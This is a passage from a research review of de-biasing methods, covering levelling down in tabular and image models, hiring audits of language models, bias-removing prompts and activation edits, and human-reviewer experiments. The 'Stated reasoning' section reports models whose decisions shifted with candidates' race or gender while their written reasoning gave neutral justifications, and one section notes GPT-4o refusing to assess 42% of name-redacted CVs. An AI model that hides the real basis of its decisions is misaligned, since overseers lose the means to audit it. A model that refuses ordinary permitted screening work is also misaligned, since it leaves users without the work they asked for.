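The disadvantaged group usually gained while the favoured group lost, which Chen, Li and colleagues call a zero-sum trade-off. Reweighting, a typical example, lowered the favoured group's selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% on average and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%, shrinking the gap from 14 points to 6. The true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people the model selects, fell from 70.4% to 64.6% in the favoured group and rose from 60.5% to 66.1% in the other.

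"Zero-sum" describes these results only loosely. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose in 164 comparisons and the favoured group's fell in 133, so in at least 31 comparisons the disadvantaged group gained without a significant loss to the favoured group. The gains and losses also differed in size. FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic records to balance the data, raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate by 4.9 points on average and lowered the favoured group's by 2.6. Adversarial training lowered the favoured group's rate by the same 2.6 points but raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.6. Some individual results were drastic. On one task, FairSMOTE cut the favoured group's true positive rate from 54% to 18%.

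The pattern held when the researchers divided people by two attributes at once, such as sex and race. The selection rate of the least favoured of the four groups rose in 57 of 84 comparisons and fell in 4. The most favoured group's rate fell in 41 and rose in 15.

Whether the favoured group's loss counts against these methods depends on the decision. The loss is unavoidable when a firm has a fixed number of interviews to give, but harder to justify when a bank or hospital has no fixed number of people it can accept.

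### Images and text

Two older studies of images and text found worse results, with de-biasing hurting the favoured group and often helping nobody. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested de-biasing methods on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photos, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The existing methods narrowed the gaps in error rates but lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that started out worse.

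Their explanation is that a large image network can learn to classify almost every training photo correctly, which leaves hardly any gap in error rates between groups on those photos. The gap appears on new photos, where the network generalises less well to one group. A penalty calculated on the training photos therefore has almost no errors to redistribute. It can still narrow the gap by making the network less accurate overall, because a model that guesses at random has equal error rates for every group.

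Models trained on tabular data make more errors on their training data, so de-biasing methods have more errors to redistribute. Chen, Li and colleagues measured an average training error of 9% with the de-biasing methods applied. The methods also moved the two groups' selection rates in the same directions on training data as on test data. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because comparing celebrity photos with census records changes both the data and the model.

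*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods on image and text data with several sensitive attributes at once. One result shows that the standard fairness measure, which considers only the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, can mislead. On CelebA, a method called FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 36% to 39% in the worst-off group and from 8% to 14% in the best-off group. The model scored as slightly fairer because the gap shrank, even though both groups were worse off.

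But their results also show that the worst-off group sometimes gained. With one sensitive attribute on CelebA, every method clearly helped that group, the best of them by 26 percentage points. With four attributes, only adversarial training beat the ordinary model, by 3 points. Adding attributes divides the data into more groups, leaving fewer examples of each to learn from. They also defined levelling down broadly, to include methods that helped the worst-off group but harmed the best-off one.

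A larger comparison has since confirmed much of this. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 de-biasing methods with an ordinary model on seven image datasets. The study used over 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, much of it to find good training settings for every method and for the ordinary model. Many published gains had come from comparisons with a poorly tuned ordinary model, and most of the de-biasing methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned one.

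The exception was RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness. It randomly distorts the training images to make them more varied. On the test data, overall performance rose on all seven datasets, and the worst-off group's performance rose on six and stayed level on the seventh. The paper's counts for the other 12 methods add up as follows.

| Result on test data, compared with the tuned ordinary model | Cases (of 83) |
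|---|---|
| Both groups better off | 22 |
| Gap narrower, favoured group worse off | 9 |
| Both groups worse off | 39 |
| Gap wider, disadvantaged group worse off | 13 |

Some of these differences are only fractions of a percentage point, but harm to both groups was the most common result. The least common was a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

In Tan and colleagues' own figures, the accuracy gap between groups was wider with RandAugment on five of the seven datasets, although they describe the method as a consistent gain in parity. On FairFace, a set of face photos, the worst-off group's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 67.7% while the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. RandAugment mostly improved the model for everyone, which is useful to a hospital that wants fewer missed cancers but not to an organisation that has to show equal rates.

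### Comparison with a trivial baseline

Making a model useless can shrink the gap in selection rates between groups, so a de-biasing method should at least do better than that. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a test. It replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the most common label in the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same answer and the gap is zero. The resulting line shows how much accuracy this crude method loses for each reduction in the gap.

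The hiring model from the first section recommended 50% of men and 30% of women and was right 76% of the time. Most applicants were not qualified, so Fairea would replace predictions with "not qualified". Replacing half of them would cut the selection rates to about 25% and 15%, halving the gap, and lower accuracy to about 68%. A method that halves the gap must therefore be more than 68% accurate to beat the baseline.

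In the original 2021 results, now mainly of historical interest, 12 widely studied methods did poorly in 49% of cases. They gave a worse trade-off than the random replacements in 15% of all cases, and reduced accuracy and increased bias in another 34%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight tasks with seven models. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced accuracy in 66%. Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases. When measured by accuracy and equality of error rates, the methods beat the baseline, or improved on the original model in both measures, in only 42% of cases. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) likewise found that most existing methods had a poor trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

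One reason is that many methods improve the measure they target but worsen others. Reject option classification aimed at equal selection rates worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3% of runs. But it worsened both accuracy and fairness in 22.6% of runs when fairness was measured by error rates. An organisation that picks a method for its published score on one measure could easily get a worse result on the measure it cares about.

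More recent methods have done better, at least in their developers' own tests. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) reports that its method, FairHOME, beat the Fairea baseline in 87.7% of cases, while existing methods made both fairness and performance worse in 6.4% to 29.2%. *FairRF* (2026) describes a method that roughly matches the best existing ones when there is a single sensitive attribute and beats them when there are several. Developers have an interest in favorable results, so a comparison by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

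*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that, on real tabular data, conventional de-biasing methods consistently did better than methods that prompt a language model with selected example records.

In the August 2025 study, Chen, Li and colleagues compared a different simple method with MirrorFair, an elaborate recent method that trains models on real and altered versions of the data and combines their predictions. The simple method set a separate cut-off for the disadvantaged group so that both groups had the same selection rate. It had a smaller gap in selection rates than MirrorFair in 19 of 32 tasks and a larger one in 4. But MirrorFair was more accurate in 24 tasks and less accurate in none, and it had a smaller gap in true positive rates in 21.

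### Where fairness improved at little cost

Reweighting has the best results among the older methods. In the tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, it improved both fairness and performance in 27% of cases and achieved a better trade-off between the two than the baseline in another 50%. It significantly reduced performance in 27% of comparisons, the lowest figure for any of the 17 methods. The researchers suggest that it does well because it corrects the imbalance in the data without altering any record. It is also simple enough for a small team to maintain, which matters because only 32% of the 62 open-source fairness tools in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) were still actively maintained.

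MirrorFair has the strongest results in the 2025 study. The disadvantaged group's selection rate and true positive rate each rose in 28 of 32 tasks, while the favoured group's selection rate fell by 1.5 points on average. Chen, Li and colleagues also applied the method only to the disadvantaged group, keeping the original predictions for everyone else. This avoided any loss to the favoured group, with about the same accuracy as the full method, but left a wider gap between the groups.

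This version works only if the decision-maker can select more people. It raised the overall selection rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points, or 33 more approvals per 1,000 applicants, compared with 23 for the full method. A lender might accept that if the extra borrowers repay, but a firm with 80 interview slots can't interview more than 80 people. This version also treats people differently by group when decisions are made, so it runs into the same legal difficulty as separate cut-offs.

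De-biasing sometimes improves an image model's performance for every group. On Fitz17k, a set of about 17,000 skin photos, Tan and colleagues tested GroupDRO, a training method that focuses on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. They measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a malignant case above a benign one. The overall figure rose from 89.7% to 90.7%, the figure for the worse-served skin-tone group rose from 88.4% to 90.1%, and the gap between groups shrank from 2.9 points to 1.9. But GroupDRO improved performance for both groups on only one of the seven datasets, so a hospital could not have assumed this result without testing for it.

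In other cases, whether de-biasing is worthwhile depends on whether the organisation cares most about equal error rates or about accuracy for the worse-served group. On CelebA, a penalty method called GapReg raised a score for equal error rates from 82 to 94 out of 100, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%, and the worse-served group lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

More training data can raise accuracy for the group a model predicts least accurately. Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic face images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. With four groups defined by sex and by the label to predict, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The researchers recommend that organisations collect more real data on the worst-served group, but a benchmark with a fixed training set cannot test that approach.

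### What these benchmarks leave out

The evidence rests on very few datasets. The 2022 and 2025 tabular studies used the same five, so their results are not independent. One of the five, from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, which no employer or lender has to decide. The image tests include tasks such as recognising wavy hair. Tan and colleagues warn against Waterbirds, a set of bird photos that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on it but performed poorly on photos of people, so it probably makes de-biasing look easier than it is.

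Results also vary with how researchers split the data. Tan and colleagues chose settings on one set of images and checked them on another. On the first set, a method called DFR improved results for both groups in all seven datasets, but on the second it did so in only two. Across the 12 methods other than RandAugment, the type of result was the same on both sets in 42 of 83 cases.

Small datasets make this worse. The German credit dataset has 1,000 records, so a 30% test set has 300. If 100 of those people belong to the smaller group and the model approves 70 of them, chance alone could move that rate by about 9 points either way. Researchers average 20 or 50 runs to deal with this, but an organisation usually deploys one trained model. Even reweighting made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of single runs.

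More fundamentally, benchmarks treat historical labels as the truth. Suppose 40 of 100 women could do a job, but biased managers recorded only 30 of them as suitable. A model that correctly identified all 40 would be marked wrong on 10 of them, while a model that copied the managers would get a perfect score. *How to be fair?* (2024) argues that the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy can therefore be false, since researchers measure both against data they already believe to be biased. It cites supporting evidence from controlled experiments with both biased and unbiased labels. Some of the accuracy losses above may not be real, but researchers would need better labels to identify which ones.

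Random splits also mean that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, so these benchmarks don't test de-biasing under distribution shift. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to test deployed systems but could not, because organisations rarely release the code and data. All of these studies treat the model's prediction as the decision, so they don't measure whether a recruiter would duplicate or undo the de-biasing.

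## Tests of de-biasing in language models

An organisation that uses a predictive model can often retrain it or move its cut-off score, but has less control over a language model. A developer such as OpenAI or Google trains a language model once, and thousands of firms then use it for tasks the developer never tested. A firm that uses a language model to screen CVs usually can't change its training data, and may get back a single word instead of a score.

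Developers build language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text that contains prejudices, which produces a "base model". In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to follow instructions and avoid offensive replies, using sample answers and people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

Developers can also use post-training to favour even-handed answers. The other main fixes for language models, introduced earlier, are instructions in the prompt and edits to the model's internal activity.

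Most tests of hiring bias use a method from labour economics. Researchers write a CV, make a copy with a different name, and compare how often the model accepts each version. The method doesn't require knowing who would do the job well, so it avoids the problem of biased labels but can't show whether the model picks good candidates.

### The reversal of hiring bias

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran this test on 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the US. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

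The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The other two slightly favoured Black names, but their results were not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

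The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. In the table, a positive number means the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
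| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

A 2-point gap matters more when the model is more selective. If it selects 60% of one group and 58% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.97. If it selects 6% and 4%, the ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

Average gaps also don't show how many decisions change with the applicant's name. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out. Some may have nothing to do with race, since two White names might also have received different answers. Still, an applicant to a firm using this model would have had a fair chance of getting a different result under another name.

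The finding that later models do not favour White names is well supported, because it holds for models from eight developers. The evidence for a reversal is weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. The test also differed from most real screening, because Gao and colleagues told the models to answer with one word and switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it. As described below, asking a model for its reasons first can change the gap.

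### Post-training as an explanation

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In their view, early models reproduced the pro-White patterns in their pre-training text, and developers at first overcorrected for these. The audit did not test this explanation, and its models also differ in size, design and pre-training data. GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training, so a change in how developers did it would have to explain the reversal. The evidence for a later return to neutrality is also weak. GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap, but GLM-5.1, another recent model, favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

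A better test compares a base model with its post-trained version. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten such pairs as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates whose CVs stated their gender, race and disability status. Across all the post-trained models, the models would choose a woman over an equally qualified man about 53% of the time, a Black candidate over a White one about 52% of the time, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one about 48% of the time.

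In the matched pairs, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. These figures probably overstate the effect of post-training on bias. The base models barely responded to qualifications, so their choices were close to random. When a model's choices become less random, every influence on them grows in this kind of analysis, including legitimate ones such as qualifications. The weight on qualifications became 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, gender and race became only about 10% to 50% more important, and disability became somewhat less important.

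*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten other pairs of base and post-trained models, using names to signal race and gender and graduation dates to signal age. Post-training changed the race and gender gaps much less in these pairs, raising the callback rates of Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 points relative to White and male applicants. Two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, accounted for nearly all of the change for race. Their base versions favoured White applicants by about 7 points. Post-training brought both gaps to within 1 point of zero, so it worked as a de-biasing method for these two models, whether or not the developers intended it to.

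The two studies partly support the post-training explanation. Post-training tended to move models towards Black and female candidates, but the shift was small when names were the only cue, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Neither study compares the post-training methods of 2023 with later ones.

Results depend heavily on how researchers signal a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers, so the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. The paper also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who preregistered their analysis and varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons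 was significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as the applicants' group.

A more recent hiring audit, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026), compared JEV, a specialised decision model, with frontier language models on 572 CVs and 11 job descriptions. JEV predicted suitability about as well as the frontier models, but small demographic biases remained here too, particularly in response to names. The audit used only two names per group, so the quirks of a single name could have affected the result.

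### Instructions against bias

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the cheapest fix, and one of the few available to firms that can only access a model over the internet. In an early study from 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at the developer Anthropic found that telling a model not to let demographic characteristics influence its decision worked well on short, invented scenarios.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this holds when the prompt is more realistic. They gave models real CVs from IT workers, with names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

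With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompt a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. When the prompt included details about Meta and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

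Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap between groups, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The largest gaps reached 12 percentage points, which could put a firm below the four-fifths threshold. For example, if a model recommended 50% of one group and 38% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.76.

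Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity on Meta's careers page from the prompts, which suggests that this language was not the main cause. Their prompts left out the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally include, so the gaps at an actual firm could be larger or smaller.

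A Japanese experiment with newer models had a similar result. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to score 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to disregard name and gender, the gap was 0.14 points, and the decrease was small enough to be due to chance. They tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better.

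Removing the names eliminated almost the whole gap, but the design guaranteed this result because the male and female versions of each CV were identical once the software had replaced the name. Real CVs often contain other clues to gender, such as a women's college or a sports club. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the CVs that had a placeholder instead of a name.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) reported much more favourable results for instructions. It compared four prompting methods with four retraining methods on seven models, and prompting generally did better. Telling GPT-4o-mini to think step by step and avoid bias raised its score on one test from 47% to 92%.

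The difference probably comes from the test. A typical question describes an office shared by a jogger and a wheelchair user and asks which of them is productive. The text gives no way to tell, so the right response is to decline to choose. Unlike a CV with a company description, these questions are obviously about prejudice, so an instruction to avoid bias makes the right response clear.

The scoring also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as free of bias if the model declined to choose or picked the person the stereotype disfavours. A model that chose at random between the jogger and the wheelchair user would score 50%, and one that always picked the wheelchair user would score 100%. Six of the seven models scored between 44% and 54% before any fix, about the same as choosing at random.

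In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple studied whether a model's existing biases persist when a user gives it a task. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the absolute difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she", averaged over 40 occupations.

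Each model linked almost exactly the same occupations to men and to women with a task prompt as without one, with correlations of at least 0.94. Prompting could still change the strength of the bias, which correlation does not measure. In Llama 3 70B, asking the question directly cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, although the pattern hardly changed.

Some instructions against bias helped a great deal on Llama 3 8B. The best method was to ask first with neutral placeholders in place of gendered words, then again with the original words. It cut the bias on that model from 28% to 6%, but it worked much less well on Mistral and Falcon.

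Even on Llama, where de-biasing succeeded, the gap narrowed because the model got worse at sentences where the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Its accuracy on these fell from 98% to 91%, while its accuracy on sentences where the pronoun went against the stereotype fell from 91% to 89%.

### Editing a model's internal activity

Besides instructing a model not to use information about race or gender, researchers can try to make that information unavailable by editing the model's internal activity. As a language model reads a CV, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at every layer of the network. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in this space. Moving the activation along that direction makes the concept stronger or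 weaker.

Karvonen and Marks used this to remove differences associated with race and gender. Their method has four steps, which they carried out separately at each layer:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few very variable numbers would not dominate. They then rescaled the result to a length of one. This gave the race direction, u.
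3. They measured how far each group's average lay along u, which is called its projection, and took the midpoint between the two, b.
4. While the model read a CV, they shifted every activation along u until its projection equalled b.

If v is the original activation and p is its projection on u, the edited activation is:

edited v = v − (p − b) × u

Suppose the average activations for Black and White people lie at 2 and 6 on the race direction, so the midpoint is 4. The correction moves activations at 5.5 and 2.5 to 4, so later layers receive the same value along this direction for both. It doesn't change anything at right angles to this direction, which should include most of the information about the candidate's experience. The researchers found a gender direction in the same way and applied both corrections together.

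A simpler method sets the projection to zero, but zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. In this example, setting it to zero would move every activation outside the range between the two groups. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on the Gemma 3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

The edit reduced gaps in all the realistic settings tested, usually to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The race direction came from scenarios that had nothing to do with colleges, so the method seems to have captured something more general than names.

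This improves considerably on earlier work. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed only about half of the racial bias from two smaller models, and that the edits did not work well on differently worded prompts.

The cost depended on the model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
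|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings with no initial bias, the edit changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points, which is some evidence against levelling down. But an academic exam tests hiring ability only indirectly, and the study had no data on which candidates were good.

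The largest practical limit is that the method requires access to a model's internals. Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, which anyone can download. A firm that pays to use GPT-4o or Claude can't make these changes, although the developer could. The study also tested only for bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women. A firm worried about age or disability bias would have to find new directions and test them.

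### Effects on other groups and abilities

A fix aimed at one kind of bias can change others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for such side effects in ten small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They applied four de-biasing methods to each model, targeting bias about gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured all four kinds of bias each time.

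Their test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. If C is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the combined score is:

score = C × (the smaller of S and 100 − S) ÷ 50

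A perfect model has C = 100 and S = 50, and scores 100. A model with C = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a fix reduces S to 55 and C to 80, the score is still 72, because the loss of coherence offsets the reduction in stereotyping.

By this measure, the fixes significantly improved the score for the bias they targeted in only 20.6% of cases (33 of 160). They significantly worsened the score in 31.5% of checks on other biases (about 151 of 480). Fixes aimed at racial bias lowered the race score by 1.7 points on average and the profession score by 3.2.

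The methods look better when judged only by whether they reduced the model's preference for the targeted stereotype.

| Method | What it changes | Preference for the stereotype fell |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | The model's stored parameters | 72.5% of runs |
| Instruction in the prompt | The input | 45% |
| Activation patching | Activity in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | Activity in the next-to-last layer | 35% |

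BiasEdit had an advantage because it learned its changes from StereoSet sentences. Its results varied the most from model to model, and in one run coherence fell by more than 20 points.

Activation patching and logit steering both remove a direction from the model's activity, but their poor results do not necessarily contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because the studies differed in important ways. Chand and colleagues removed the direction completely instead of moving activations to a midpoint, and did so only in the last few layers of much smaller models. They also measured word associations instead of hiring decisions. Their results justify checking for side effects but are a poor guide to how often these would occur in a large model screening CVs.

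StereoSet has well-known flaws, including unclear sentences and stereotypes that may not reflect real prejudice. Only 78 of the items used concern religion, so changing one answer moves the religion score by more than a point. This may partly explain why religion showed some of the largest side effects, both good and bad.

De-biasing can also have helpful side effects. When Xu and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that contradict gender stereotypes, scores for other kinds of bias improved about as much as when the training covered all kinds. But Qwen2.5 scored slightly worse after the full training. Another of their methods trains a model to be biased, then subtracts the resulting changes from the original model. It reduced bias more than the other retraining methods but badly damaged the models. Llama 3.1's score on a test of everyday cause and effect fell from 94% to 60%.

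In hiring, groups that researchers study less seem to fare worse. Bone and colleagues found that post-training lowered callbacks for applicants over 45 by 3.6 points compared with those under 35. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction, a more consistent result than for race or gender. In the one model family where they could examine each stage of post-training, the change came mainly from training on sample answers, which also improved the model's judgment of qualifications more than any other stage.

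Post-training also made the models agree with each other more, which matters if many employers use similar ones. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of this increase came from agreement about qualifications, but the share was higher for older applicants (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%). An employer can't detect these shared rejections by auditing only its own model.

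Wang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the disability penalty. In the safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, arguments for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This shortage is consistent with the penalty, but they did not test whether retraining the model with more such examples would reduce it. The models chose disabled candidates about 6% less often, a much smaller penalty than in a review of field experiments, which found that human employers gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive responses.

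### Direct and indirect tests

A model can pass a direct question about prejudice and still associate groups with stereotypes. The best-known evidence is a peer-reviewed study by Bai, Wang and colleagues, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect a group with a trait. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this study, models that had passed direct tests of bias showed widespread stereotypes on the adapted test.

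Sivakumar and colleagues used pronoun experiments to compare the base and post-trained versions of two models, and found that post-training only slightly weakened the associations between occupations and gender. It reduced average bias from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon, and both models linked almost the same occupations with each gender as before.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested seven newer models on seven kinds of task. They conclude in their abstract that models counter stereotypes when asked directly and reproduce them when asked indirectly, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. In the most direct task, which asked models to give authority or resources to one of two groups, the models refused 16% of the time and chose the stereotypical option in 98% of the remaining cases. In an indirect task that asked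 models to complete sentences, the figure was lower, at 82%.

In the same study, models asked to fill in a blank with a racial group refused 13.6% of the prompts that described someone negatively but only 3.4% of those that described someone positively. Post-training may therefore teach models to avoid insulting one group without teaching them to stop praising another, which a benchmark that counts only insults would not detect.

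Indirect tests don't predict hiring decisions well. A model can associate engineers with men in a pronoun test and still favour women when it screens CVs, as most recent models do. The association could affect other tasks, such as writing a reference or a job advertisement.

### Stated reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. If bias showed up in this reasoning, a person checking the output could catch it without running a paired test. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in settings where the models' decisions were clearly biased. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no mentions of race or gender.

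They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length. In one setting, it recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 CVs, changing the race or gender signal changed the decision. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even in these cases, and gave neutral-sounding justifications instead.

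Requiring reasoning can change the decision, as it did when it removed the gap in the Meta setting, but the written reasoning doesn't reveal the cause of a gap that remains. Screening CVs may be an especially hard case, because almost any CV contains something that could justify either decision. When a model needs intermediate steps to reach the answer, as in a long calculation, its written reasoning may be a better record of how it got there.

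A recruiter who reads one of these explanations therefore sees a plausible reason for rejecting the candidate, but no sign that the same candidate would have got an interview under a different name. Running the same CV again under a different name takes seconds and can reveal the difference.

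## Controlled experiments on human reviewers

In laboratory experiments, researchers have measured how often reviewers correct biased or wrong advice and how often they follow it.

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind. Online workers predicted how defendants would behave if a court released them before trial, and earned more for accurate predictions. Some also saw a score from a risk assessment tool. These workers still predicted less accurately than the tool alone, and the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. An audit of the tool would miss this bias because it arises from how people use the score.

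Scores may also change how much weight people give to different aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that a judge has to balance risk against other aims. If a score makes the judge give more weight to risk and less to those aims, more accurate predictions won't necessarily lead to better decisions.

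### Fair and discriminatory advice to professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested biased advice on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The average applicant got 61 sums right and sent back 108 units.

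The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. To make the "fair" models, the researchers first tried standard de-biasing software, but it didn't give satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once. They left out both attributes instead, which lowered accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%.

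Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with no AI, a fair model or a generic model. The screen showed a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic, so a user of the generic model might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told the professionals whether their model took gender and nationality into account. Pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

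The professionals mostly ignored the models' advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones.

The reviewers' own judgment was not a good reason to ignore the models' recommendations. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares the applicants the reviewers chose with those the models recommended.

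| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicant HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicant the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Units repaid by the applicant bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Units repaid by the applicant the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and AI advice didn't help. The models' advantage would probably be smaller with new applicants, because the researchers tested them only on the pool they were trained on.

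The professionals rarely followed the advice, but it still affected whom they chose. Without AI, HR staff favoured women, while bankers showed no preference. With the fair models, the overall preference for women disappeared. With the generic models, it turned into a preference for men, mainly among male professionals. So in this experiment, reducing gender bias meant treating men better than before.

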